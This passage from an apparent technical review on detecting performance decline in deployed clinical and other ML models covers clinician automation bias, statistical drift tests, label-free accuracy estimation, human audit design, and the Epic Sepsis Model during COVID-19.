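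Everyone first saw two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers had deliberately built the biased models to use irrelevant features. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. At random, 226 clinicians also got heat maps of the X-rays and 231 did not. The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

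| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it does rule out one large enough to cancel the damage. Explanations also improved accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. If clinicians had used them mainly to catch bad predictions, the improvement would probably have been much larger with the biased models than with the standard one.

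For the model that relied on age, the heat maps did show the problem by highlighting areas of low bone density. But a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it indicated the patient's age, and conclude that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

This evidence bears on distribution shift only by analogy, because the researchers built the bias into the models and the deployment data had not changed. A biased model resembles one that learned a shortcut in one hospital and then moved to another where the shortcut no longer works. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, so the study measured how clinicians reacted to individual pieces of bad advice, not whether they would notice a decline over several months.

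*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found similar results. Tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring, some with no AI, some with only an AI's suggestion, and others with highlighted text or written reasoning as well. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made significantly more errors than those who had no AI. With only the suggestion, tutors answered about 66% of these questions incorrectly, and online participants about 76%.

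Explanations can even increase over-reliance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that they sometimes make an answer look more authoritative, and *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research showing that confident or human-like wording has this effect. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations help only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This may explain why results vary. A nurse can check "creatinine: 52.3" at a glance, but she may need longer to work out why a model has highlighted a patient's ribs than to read the X-ray herself. The interactive explanations that Liu and colleagues tested took effort to use and did not make people's decisions more accurate.

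One alternative is to withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and found less harm overall but more missed diagnoses. After a shift, the model's stated confidence may no longer be a good guide to which predictions are doubtful.

### Explanation shift

Explanations may be more useful to a statistical test than to a person. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose comparing the attributions of a whole batch of new cases with those of cases from the training distribution. Their detector works as follows:

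1. Train the model as usual, and calculate its attributions for held-out cases from the training distribution.
2. Calculate its attributions for the new cases, which need no outcome labels.
3. Train a second classifier to tell from the attributions alone whether a case is old or new.
4. Measure that classifier's AUROC on cases it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that the model uses its inputs in much the same way as before, and a higher value means that something has changed.
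5. Look at the second classifier's weights to see which features are responsible.

After the change of units, this classifier would easily separate old patients from new ones, and its largest weight would be on creatinine. A two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, would also detect the change. Attributions work better when the changed input doesn't matter to the model. An input with a weight of zero always contributes zero, so even a large change in it raises no alarm.

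Attributions can also reveal changes that don't show up in the predictions. Suppose a model adds two inputs. In training, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in deployment the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that tracked only predictions would miss the shift. But the first input's average attribution has risen by 1 and the second's has fallen by 1. With Shapley values, any change in the distribution of predictions must also appear in the attributions, because the attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant.

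In another test, two inputs were uncorrelated in training but had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Separate tests on each input found no significant change across 50,000 cases (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the attributions found a highly significant one. The model had learned to multiply the two inputs, so each input's contribution depended on the other input.

Mougan and colleagues also applied the detector to American census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, and compared its attributions with those for each state and Puerto Rico in 2018. The detected change was smallest in California and largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the most important feature.

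The detector doesn't show whether the model's predictions have become worse. If a hospital starts using an alert model on a geriatric ward, age will contribute more to almost every score, and the detector will raise an alarm even if all the predictions are right. It also can't detect a concept shift, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Explanations are most useful to developers who already suspect a particular shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues advise them to choose images that contain the suspected signal and to explain the score for the class associated with it. Developers can then add the signal to other images and see whether the predictions change. This directly tests whether the model relies on the signal, and it also works for signals such as blur that heat maps miss.

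When a monitor raises an alarm, attributions can help an organisation direct its investigation by showing which inputs have changed in a way that affects the model. Staff then know whether to call the laboratory or the scanner's manufacturer. Mougan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic and census data, and it is not yet known whether it works with images or text.

The case that explanations help end users notice a shift is weaker. An attribution that gives an absurd weight to a familiar measurement may well expose a recording error, though none of these experiments tested that. The experiments give no good reason to rely on clinicians to notice from heat maps that a model has begun to fail, so a hospital that installs a model with explanations still needs another way to detect failure.

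## Statistical monitoring without outcome labels

A hospital's logs contain every input and prediction as soon as the model runs, but the outcomes may take weeks to arrive. Software can analyse these logs every day for thousands of patients, so it doesn't have the nurse's problem of too few cases. But it can't count errors without outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, notes that engineers instead use changes in the inputs and predictions as proxies for performance. Other methods try to estimate the model's accuracy directly, or measure how much several equally good models disagree.

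### Comparing new data with old

The simplest approach is a two-sample test of the old data against the new. For a single feature, such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

1. Take $n$ cases from the training distribution and $m$ recent cases.
2. For every value $z$, calculate the share of old cases at or below $z$, $F_0(z)$, and the share of new cases, $F_*(z)$.
3. Find the largest gap, $D = \max_z |F_0(z) - F_*(z)|$.
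4. Raise an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, this is about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$.

If 30% of the old patients are under 60 but only 18% of the new ones are, the gap at age 60 is 0.12. With 1,000 patients in each set, the threshold is 0.061, so the hospital gets an alarm.

Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how the features relate to one another. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of them at once. It uses a similarity score $k(a,b)$, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

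$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(x^*,x^{*\prime})} - 2\,\overline{k(x,x^*)}$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs of old cases, pairs of new cases, and pairs with one of each. If nothing has changed, mixed pairs are about as similar as the others and the value is close to zero. To find the threshold, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new cases together and recalculates the value. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original.

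Another option is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as the explanation-shift detector does, but on the inputs themselves. It learns from half of the cases and is tested on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new cases and no shift, it should be right about 50% of the time. With 200 test cases, an accuracy above about 57% is enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

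Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created ten kinds of shift, for example by adding noise, rotating the images, or removing images of one class. Because tests work poorly on thousands of raw pixels, they first summarised each image in fewer numbers. The best summary overall was the list of probabilities that the image classifier itself produced, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability. The table gives the share of shifts that this method and the old-or-new classifier detected:

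| New images | Tests on the model's probabilities | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

The result is convenient, because an organisation already has the model's probabilities and doesn't need to build anything else. But detection rates for some kinds of shift were far from the average. With 1,000 images, the tests on probabilities detected 97% of the strongest rotations and distortions but only 40% of the shifts that removed images of one class. They also had trouble when a shift affected only some of the images, as can happen when a hospital begins to admit a few patients of a new kind. If a shift affected one image in ten, they detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

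### False alarms and harmless shifts

A test at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A hospital that tests 50 features every day will get an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, or more than 900 a year. If the features are independent, about 8% of days will have no false alarms.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The hospital would test each feature at the 0.1% level, which limits the daily chance of any false alarm to 5%. It would then expect false alarms on at most about 18 days a year. But the tests become less sensitive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rises by a factor of about 1.44, so the hospital needs about twice as many cases to detect a difference of the same size.

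The correction doesn't help with shifts that are real but harmless. A two-sample test checks whether two distributions are identical, and those of two different months almost never are. Suppose that patients' ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, and that the average age rises by nine months. The largest gap between the two age distributions is then 0.020. The threshold depends on the number of patients:

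| Patients in each set | Threshold at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

The test will usually miss the change with 1,000 patients in each set and almost always detect it with 100,000, even though the change probably makes no difference to the model. A large hospital that applies a standard significance test to all its data will therefore get alarms about trivial changes.

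Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real data too. In one test, the old set of photographs showed 100 objects from one side and the new set showed them from the other. Their methods detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The methods also detected a shift between the training and test images of the MNIST digits, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

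An organisation can base its alarms on the size of a change instead of its statistical significance, but it must then decide what size matters. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, reports that engineers often rely on their own judgement and use rules such as alerting whenever the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. The review lists alert fatigue as one of the three main problems practitioners report, and attributes it partly to two-sample tests that raise too many alarms.

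The same test result can also have different causes that need different responses. The review gives the example of a shop whose logs suddenly show fewer visits from younger users. An advertising campaign aimed at older customers may have temporarily changed the mix, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a fault may have corrupted the logs, in which case someone has to repair it.

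To find out whether a shift does harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining correct labels for the cases that the old-or-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of cases. However, the check still needs some labels, and the model may be less accurate on the most unusual cases than it is overall.

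### Chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reported how such monitors would have responded to COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 findings. From March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage appeared much more often, and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

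The main monitor described each X-ray using the model's own 14 predictions and 512 numbers from a separate network. It used MMD to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. It detected, with a delay, the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave. Meanwhile, the model's average AUROC stayed about the same.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. Their result also means that detecting drift was a poor way to tell whether performance had changed, which matters more to a hospital deciding whether to keep using the model. The model may still have got worse despite its stable AUROC, since an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them, and the software that extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports may have made errors. The p-values were also not corrected for repeated testing, so some alarms would have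 occurred by chance.

The researchers then created artificial shifts by replacing some images in a set of 4,000 with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18–35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients aged 65 or over. This may be partly because young patients were rare. Replacing 5% of the images raised their share from 6% to about 11%, while replacing 30% raised the older group's share only from 62% to about 73%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because an increase in inpatients, who made up 57% of the patients, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients, who made up 19%. A hospital therefore can't assume that its monitor will detect shifts equally well for all patient groups.

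Detection also depended on sample size. When the researchers replaced images to increase the share of men, the monitor raised an alarm at 40% replacement with 4,000 images, but never with 500. According to Kore and colleagues, a small provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to collect labels and measure performance again.

### Changes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

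More data and better tests would make these monitors more sensitive, but no amount of unlabelled data can reveal a pure concept shift. The proof compares two possible worlds:

- In world A, nothing has changed. The inputs follow $p_0(x)$ and the answers follow $p_0(y|x)$.
- In world B, the inputs still follow $p_0(x)$, but the answers now follow a different relation, $p_*(y|x)$.

A monitor without outcome labels can use the old labelled data $D_0$, the model $f$, and the new inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The predictions add nothing, because they are calculated from the inputs. If the new cases are independent, the joint distribution of the old data and the new inputs is

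$$p(D_0)\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_0(x_i)$$

in both worlds. Any rule for raising an alarm is a function of these quantities, possibly combined with random numbers of its own, so

$$P(\text{alarm in world B}) = P(\text{alarm in world A})$$

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate, because nothing has changed in world A. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore detect the change in world B 5% of the time, no matter how many cases it has or how harmful the change is, even if every answer flips.

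The same argument applies when the inputs have changed. Two worlds can share the new input distribution $p_*(x)$ but differ in $p_*(y|x)$. Any method without new labels will then estimate the same accuracy in both, although the true accuracies differ. Such an estimate is therefore reliable only to the extent that its assumption about $p_*(y|x)$ is accurate.

This limit is less severe in practice, because many events change the inputs and the answers together. Vaccination, for example, changed both the risk from COVID-19 and the mix of patients in hospital. An organisation may also learn of a change without any statistics. A hospital that adopts a new definition of sepsis has presumably told its staff, and someone who knows about the model can work out that its predictions are out of date.

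### Estimating accuracy by importance weighting

Importance weighting uses old cases with known outcomes to estimate the model's performance on new ones. It assumes a covariate shift, so that $p_*(y|x) = p_0(y|x)$. The expected loss in deployment can then be written as an average over the training distribution:

$$R_*(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\left[\frac{p_*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

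The fraction is the weight $w(x)$. A kind of patient who is three times as common as before counts three times as much. The method has four steps:

1. Take held-out cases with known outcomes, and recent inputs without outcomes.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $d(x)$ that a case is new. With equal numbers of old and new cases, the weight is $w(x) = d(x)/(1-d(x))$.
3. Calculate the model's loss on each held-out case and take the weighted average.
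4. Raise an alarm if the estimate exceeds the highest loss the organisation will accept.

An earlier example involved an alert model with an error rate of 10% for patients under 85 and 40% for older ones, who made up 1% of the training data. For a geriatric ward where half the patients are in the older group, each older patient in the labeled data gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each younger one a weight of 0.50/0.99, or about 0.51. The weighted error rate is 25%, which matches the true rate on the ward, and the hospital can calculate it on the first day, before any outcomes are known. A harmless shift would not raise an alarm, because the weighted error rate would stay the same.

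The estimate is much less precise than an ordinary test result because only 100 of the 10,000 held-out patients are in the older group, yet they carry half the total weight. A common formula for the effective number of cases, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 400. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 30%. Limiting the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it. With a limit of 5, the estimate would be 12.7%, about half the true error rate. If the training data included nobody over 85, calculating the weight for those patients would require dividing by zero, so no estimate would be possible for them.

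The assumption about $p(y|x)$ can also fail because of a recording fault. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simulated a change in behaviour by adding more users who listened less, the importance-weighted estimate was off by 0.01. When they simulated a database fault that recorded zero listening for half of the users, the estimate was off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

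In the old data, users with zero listening had stopped using the service and were likely to leave. After the fault, many users with a recorded zero were as active as before. The method gave extra weight to the old inactive users, who were a poor match for these active ones. The fault had changed the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcomes, even though people's behaviour was the same.

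### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A simpler estimate uses the model's stated confidence. If its probabilities are well calibrated on the new data, its expected accuracy is its average confidence:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_k\, p_k(x_i)$$

A model that is 95% confident about half of the new cases and 75% confident about the rest should get 85% of them right. The organisation raises an alarm when this estimate falls too low. Some versions of this method use old labelled cases to correct for ordinary overconfidence. For example, if the model got 85% of those cases right, the developer finds the confidence level that 85% of them exceeded. The estimated accuracy is then the share of new cases above that level.

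These estimates need only the logged probabilities, but they fail when accuracy drops and confidence doesn't, which is common under a harmful shift. In the earlier example of selective prediction, an estimate based on confidence would have stayed at 91.5% while accuracy fell to 68.5%. Some faults can raise the estimate. For example, the change of units for creatinine would raise it by pushing the alert model's probabilities to almost 100%.

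### Disagreement among equally good models

Models that fit the training data equally well, like the networks in an ensemble, may still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. When two models give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, possibly the deployed one.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in three stages:

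1. **Training.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The network's prediction is the answer with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibration.** The software draws a batch of $m$ familiar cases that were not used in training. It samples $K$ alternative sets of answers from the range of plausible scores, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's predictions. It repeats this for many batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
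3. **Deployment.** The software does the same calculation for $m$ new cases and raises an alarm if the result is in the top $\alpha$ of the values from calibration, for example the top 10%.

The monitor needs no outcome labels after deployment. It also doesn't need the training data, which a hospital may not have if it bought its model.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that searches through every model with a low enough error on the training distribution. The proof covers yes-or-no questions and assumes that there is no concept shift. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

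$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{\,d - n\varepsilon_0^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, $d$ measures how complex the class of models is, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a small safety margin on the error rate. The extra term is small only if $n\varepsilon_0^2$ is well above $d$. With a margin of 0.05 and a complexity of 1,000, that takes more than 400,000 training cases, and large neural networks are far more complex than this.

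With enough new cases, the idealised version also detects a harmful shift with high probability, but only if the greatest disagreement is higher on new inputs than on old ones. Otherwise the detection rate is no better than about $\alpha$, however many cases there are. A poorly trained model can fail to meet this condition because its alternatives may already disagree with it a great deal on old inputs.

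The proof also has a gap, because "harmful" here means that some equally good model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before. Such a model exists whenever the deployed model has got worse, provided that the true rule is in the class. But it may also exist when the deployed model is still right and the alternative is wrong. The paper claims that its existence does imply harm under two conditions. The old and new input distributions must differ by at most $\kappa$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The rate of disagreement must also rise by at least $2(\kappa+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is an error rate on the training distribution. These conditions can't both hold, because disagreement between two fixed models is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most $\kappa$. The guarantee against false alarms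 therefore doesn't cover every harmless shift.

The practical version also differs from the idealised one because it samples the answer to each case separately, so a set of sampled answers doesn't correspond to any single alternative model. The expected disagreement on a case is one minus the average probability that the sampled scores give to the network's own answer. D3M is therefore close to a test of whether the network has become less confident, and a network that is confidently wrong about new patients might not trigger it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that varying only the last layer makes the sampled answers less diverse.

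They tested D3M on three shifts that were known to make models worse. These were patients from different hospitals in a heart disease dataset, a new collection of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of runs in which each method raised an alarm after 50 new cases, with a significance level of 10%:

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
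|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, did slightly better than D3M overall, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during deployment. Both did far better on CIFAR-10.1 than methods that only compare distributions. D3M's results were erratic. On the heart disease data, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repetitions, and the rate was lower with 20 cases (25%) than with 10 (38%).

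The most useful test for a hospital may be one in which the model's performance hardly fell. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days and applied it to later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18–52 and applied it to groups with increasing shares of older patients, its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the other methods did.

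### Reproducing the shift on old cases

Importance weighting gave poor estimates for the streaming service because it treated a recording fault as a change in the users. Leest and colleagues propose handling recording faults and changes in users separately. Their method, counterfactual model testing, reproduces the current conditions on old cases whose outcomes are known.

Suppose that the laboratory has changed its creatinine units, as in the earlier example, and that the hospital has also begun to admit more elderly patients. The hospital would proceed as follows:

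1. Find out from the laboratory's records that the unit has changed.
2. Take old patients with known outcomes and multiply their creatinine values by 88.
3. Weight these patients to match the current mix, using only features that the fault doesn't affect, such as age.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This gives an estimate of its current performance.
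5. Repeat the test with the original creatinine values. The difference is the estimated benefit of repairing the fault.

The first step provides information that the inputs alone can't. High creatinine values could also come from patients with failing kidneys, and the method uses records of how the data were produced to tell the difference. Many systems already keep such records, including whether a database lookup succeeded and when someone last updated a table. The method also makes better use of missing and late inputs, which accompanied the loss of calibration in two of the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed. Instead of only counting these inputs, the hospital can test how much they harm the predictions.

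Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated faults to real data. They used twelve public datasets from a benchmark called TableShift and three prediction tasks that followed events over time, including the streaming service and loan defaults. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data:

| Estimate | TableShift | Streaming service | Loan defaults |
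|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce the fault and the new population | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The full method did best in most comparisons, but for the F1 score on loan defaults, assuming no change gave a smaller error (2.90 against 3.39). In the main experiments, the researchers also assumed that someone had correctly identified every fault. In a further test with four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as the researchers left more faults unidentified. The method has not yet been tried on real faults in a working system.

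Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring for the streaming service, with five faults and a 37-day wait for outcome labels. In week 6, the most widespread fault was a failed lookup, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. A change in how the system recorded payment methods mattered more.

In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect it. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, so they did not cause it. The share of subscribers who left had almost doubled from the week before, and Leest and colleagues did not establish why. If the only change was that subscribers with the same recorded features became more likely to leave, no analysis of unlabelled data could have detected it.

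## Human review: which cases to check and who can stop the system

Unlabelled data can't reveal every harmful shift, so someone has to establish the correct answer for at least some cases. A reviewer, such as a senior clinician, can often do this within days by reading a patient's notes, looking at a scan again or ordering another test. Her time is limited, so the hospital has to decide which cases she checks. It also has to decide who can switch the model off if she finds too many errors.

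### Four ways to choose cases

| The reviewer checks | Errors she misses | Do the results give the model's error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with low confidence | Confident errors | No |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Errors on inputs that look ordinary | No |
| Cases that users complain about | Errors that users don't notice or that cost them nothing | No |
| A random sample | Most individual errors, because the sample is small | Yes |

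Selective prediction uses only the model's confidence to decide which cases go to a person. Another method, learning to defer, also estimates how well the person would do. If the model is right with probability $a(x)$ and the person with probability $h(x)$, the case goes to the person when

$$h(x) > a(x) + c$$

where $c$ is the cost of her time on the same scale. Suppose that the cost is 0.05 and the model has a 70% chance of being right. The case then goes to a clinician with an 80% chance of being right, but not to one with a 72% chance. Developers have to estimate both probabilities from past cases, and they rarely know what a clinician would have decided about every case, because she saw only those that someone sent her. After a shift, both estimates may be out of date.

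Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy left confident predictions to the AI and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond dividing the cases this way. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. After a distribution shift, this policy can leave nobody to catch the model's confident errors.

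Software can also flag inputs that are unlike the training data. A simple rule flags any patient with a value outside the range seen in training. With 10,000 training patients and 50 measurements, this rule would flag at most about 1% of ordinary new patients. It would catch creatinine values in the wrong unit, but it would miss an 88-year-old if the training data included a single 90-year-old. A stricter rule might flag any patient with a value outside the middle 99% of the training values for that measurement. If the 50 measurements were independent, the stricter rule would flag about 40% of ordinary patients, far too many to review.

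Complaints depend on users noticing problems and knowing where to report them. In Britain, clinicians can report problems with medicines and medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme. Many don't know that the scheme also covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, which summarises evidence that 761 individuals and organisations gave to a commission set up by the medicines regulator.

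A random audit gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate because every prediction has the same chance of selection, regardless of how confident the model was, how odd the input looked or whether anyone complained. However, it finds few of the individual errors. If 1,500 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, a random sample of 253 will contain about 38 of them.

### Warnings and endorsements

A warning about an unusual input can also go to the end user. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether such warnings help people correct an AI's numerical predictions. They expected people to adjust every prediction by a similar amount, although predictions for unusual cases (outliers) need larger adjustments than predictions for familiar cases (inliers).

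Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Its predictions are 0.2 days too low for familiar patients and 3 days too low for unusual ones. A nurse who can't tell the two groups apart, and who sees equal numbers of each, might add 1.6 days to every prediction. She would be off by 1.4 days every time. If she saw only one group, she could learn the right correction for it.

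In the first experiment, participants who saw both inliers and outliers were 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than participants who saw only one kind. In the second experiment, some participants received a warning when a case had unusual values, and others received an endorsement when its values were in the normal range. Warnings reduced the distance from the optimal prediction by an average of 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the training range.

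If the 49% reduction applied to participants in the first experiment, they would still be about 24% to 41% further from the optimum than people who saw only one kind of case. Even so, the result is more encouraging than most results on explanations. The message gives the user a fact that she can't see for herself, and she can respond to it simply.

Endorsements carry a risk that warnings don't, because a user may take an endorsement to mean that the prediction is right, when it means only that the input resembles the training data. If a hospital adopted a new definition of sepsis, for example, predictions for patients with ordinary measurements would still get endorsements, however many of those predictions were wrong.

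### How large an audit has to be

A hospital can combine a random audit with other ways of choosing cases. In the earlier example of selective prediction, a shift raised the number of errors from 45 to 270 among the 900 predictions that the clinician didn't check. If she also checked 50 of those 900 at random, she would expect to find two or three errors before the shift and 15 after it. If the hospital raises an alarm at seven or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%, and the chance of detecting the shift is over 99%.

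She can also use the sample to estimate the total number of errors. Each of the 50 cases represents 18 of the 900. Adding the 45 errors she finds among the 100 low-confidence cases gives an estimate of 45 + 15 × 18 = 315 errors, which is the true figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 200 to 430, so fifty extra cases are enough to detect a collapse but not to measure it precisely.

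Smaller changes require larger samples. A nurse would take at least 13 weeks to see the 253 cases needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. A hospital can reach that number much sooner by pooling. Suppose that software picks one case a week at random from each nurse's patients and sends it to a reviewer:

| Nurses | Weeks to detect a rise from 10% to 15% (253 cases) | Weeks to detect a rise from 10% to 12% (1,471 cases) |
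|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 1,471 |
| 10 | 26 | 148 |
| 100 | 3 | 15 |
| 500 | 1 | 3 |

With 100 nurses, the hospital detects the larger rise in three weeks by checking 5% of predictions. The software should pick the cases, because nurses might choose the ones they remember best.

Pooling cases can hide a local failure. If the error rate rises to 15% on one ward in ten and stays at 10% on the others, the overall rate rises only to 10.5%. Detecting the change would take about 22,600 pooled cases but only 253 from the affected ward. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes the same point about systems that remain accurate overall but get worse in one hospital, on one generation of devices or for one group of patients. The audit should therefore record where each case came from and take extra cases from small groups.

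An audit of an alert model should include patients without an alert. In the example where sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the share of these patients who fell ill rose from 2.4% to 4.7%. Detecting that rise requires a sample of about 350 patients. One nurse is unlikely to be able to follow up that many, but sampling one patient per nurse per week across 100 nurses would provide enough in four weeks.

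### Judging before seeing the prediction

An audit measures the model's error rate by comparing its predictions with a reviewer's judgement. If she sees the prediction first, automation bias may lead her to accept an error, and the audit won't count it.

Suppose a reviewer catches 45% of the model's errors, about the same share as the very experienced radiologists caught in the mammogram experiment, and never disputes a correct prediction. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% will then look like a rise from 4.5% to 6.75%. The hospital will underestimate the error rate by more than half, and it will need 603 cases instead of 253 to detect the rise.

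Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) studied it in people who had reason to trust an AI too much, because they were told it was 85% accurate when its true accuracy was 70.8%. The researchers considered this gap realistic when training and test data differ. They varied the time participants had for each decision to see whether extra time would help them move away from a wrong prediction. Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's prediction can't be anchored to it when they make that judgment.

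Independent reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the model. If the model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the share of cases on which they disagree rises from 18% to 22%. Another clinician should therefore settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. Even then, the audit will miss cases where the model and the first reviewer gave the same wrong answer.

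The review software can save a clinician's first judgement before it shows her the prediction. She can then use both to decide on treatment, but the audit uses only her first judgement.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2020

In the best-known case of a hospital stopping a model after a suspected shift, the first signal came from nurses. The model was the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 for their chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital raised an alert for inpatients at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used a threshold of 5 or 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

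In spring 2020, Michigan's nurses reported that the number of alerts had risen to a level that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether alerts had really increased. They used the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, applied a threshold of 6, and counted at most one alert per patient per day:

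| Time relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

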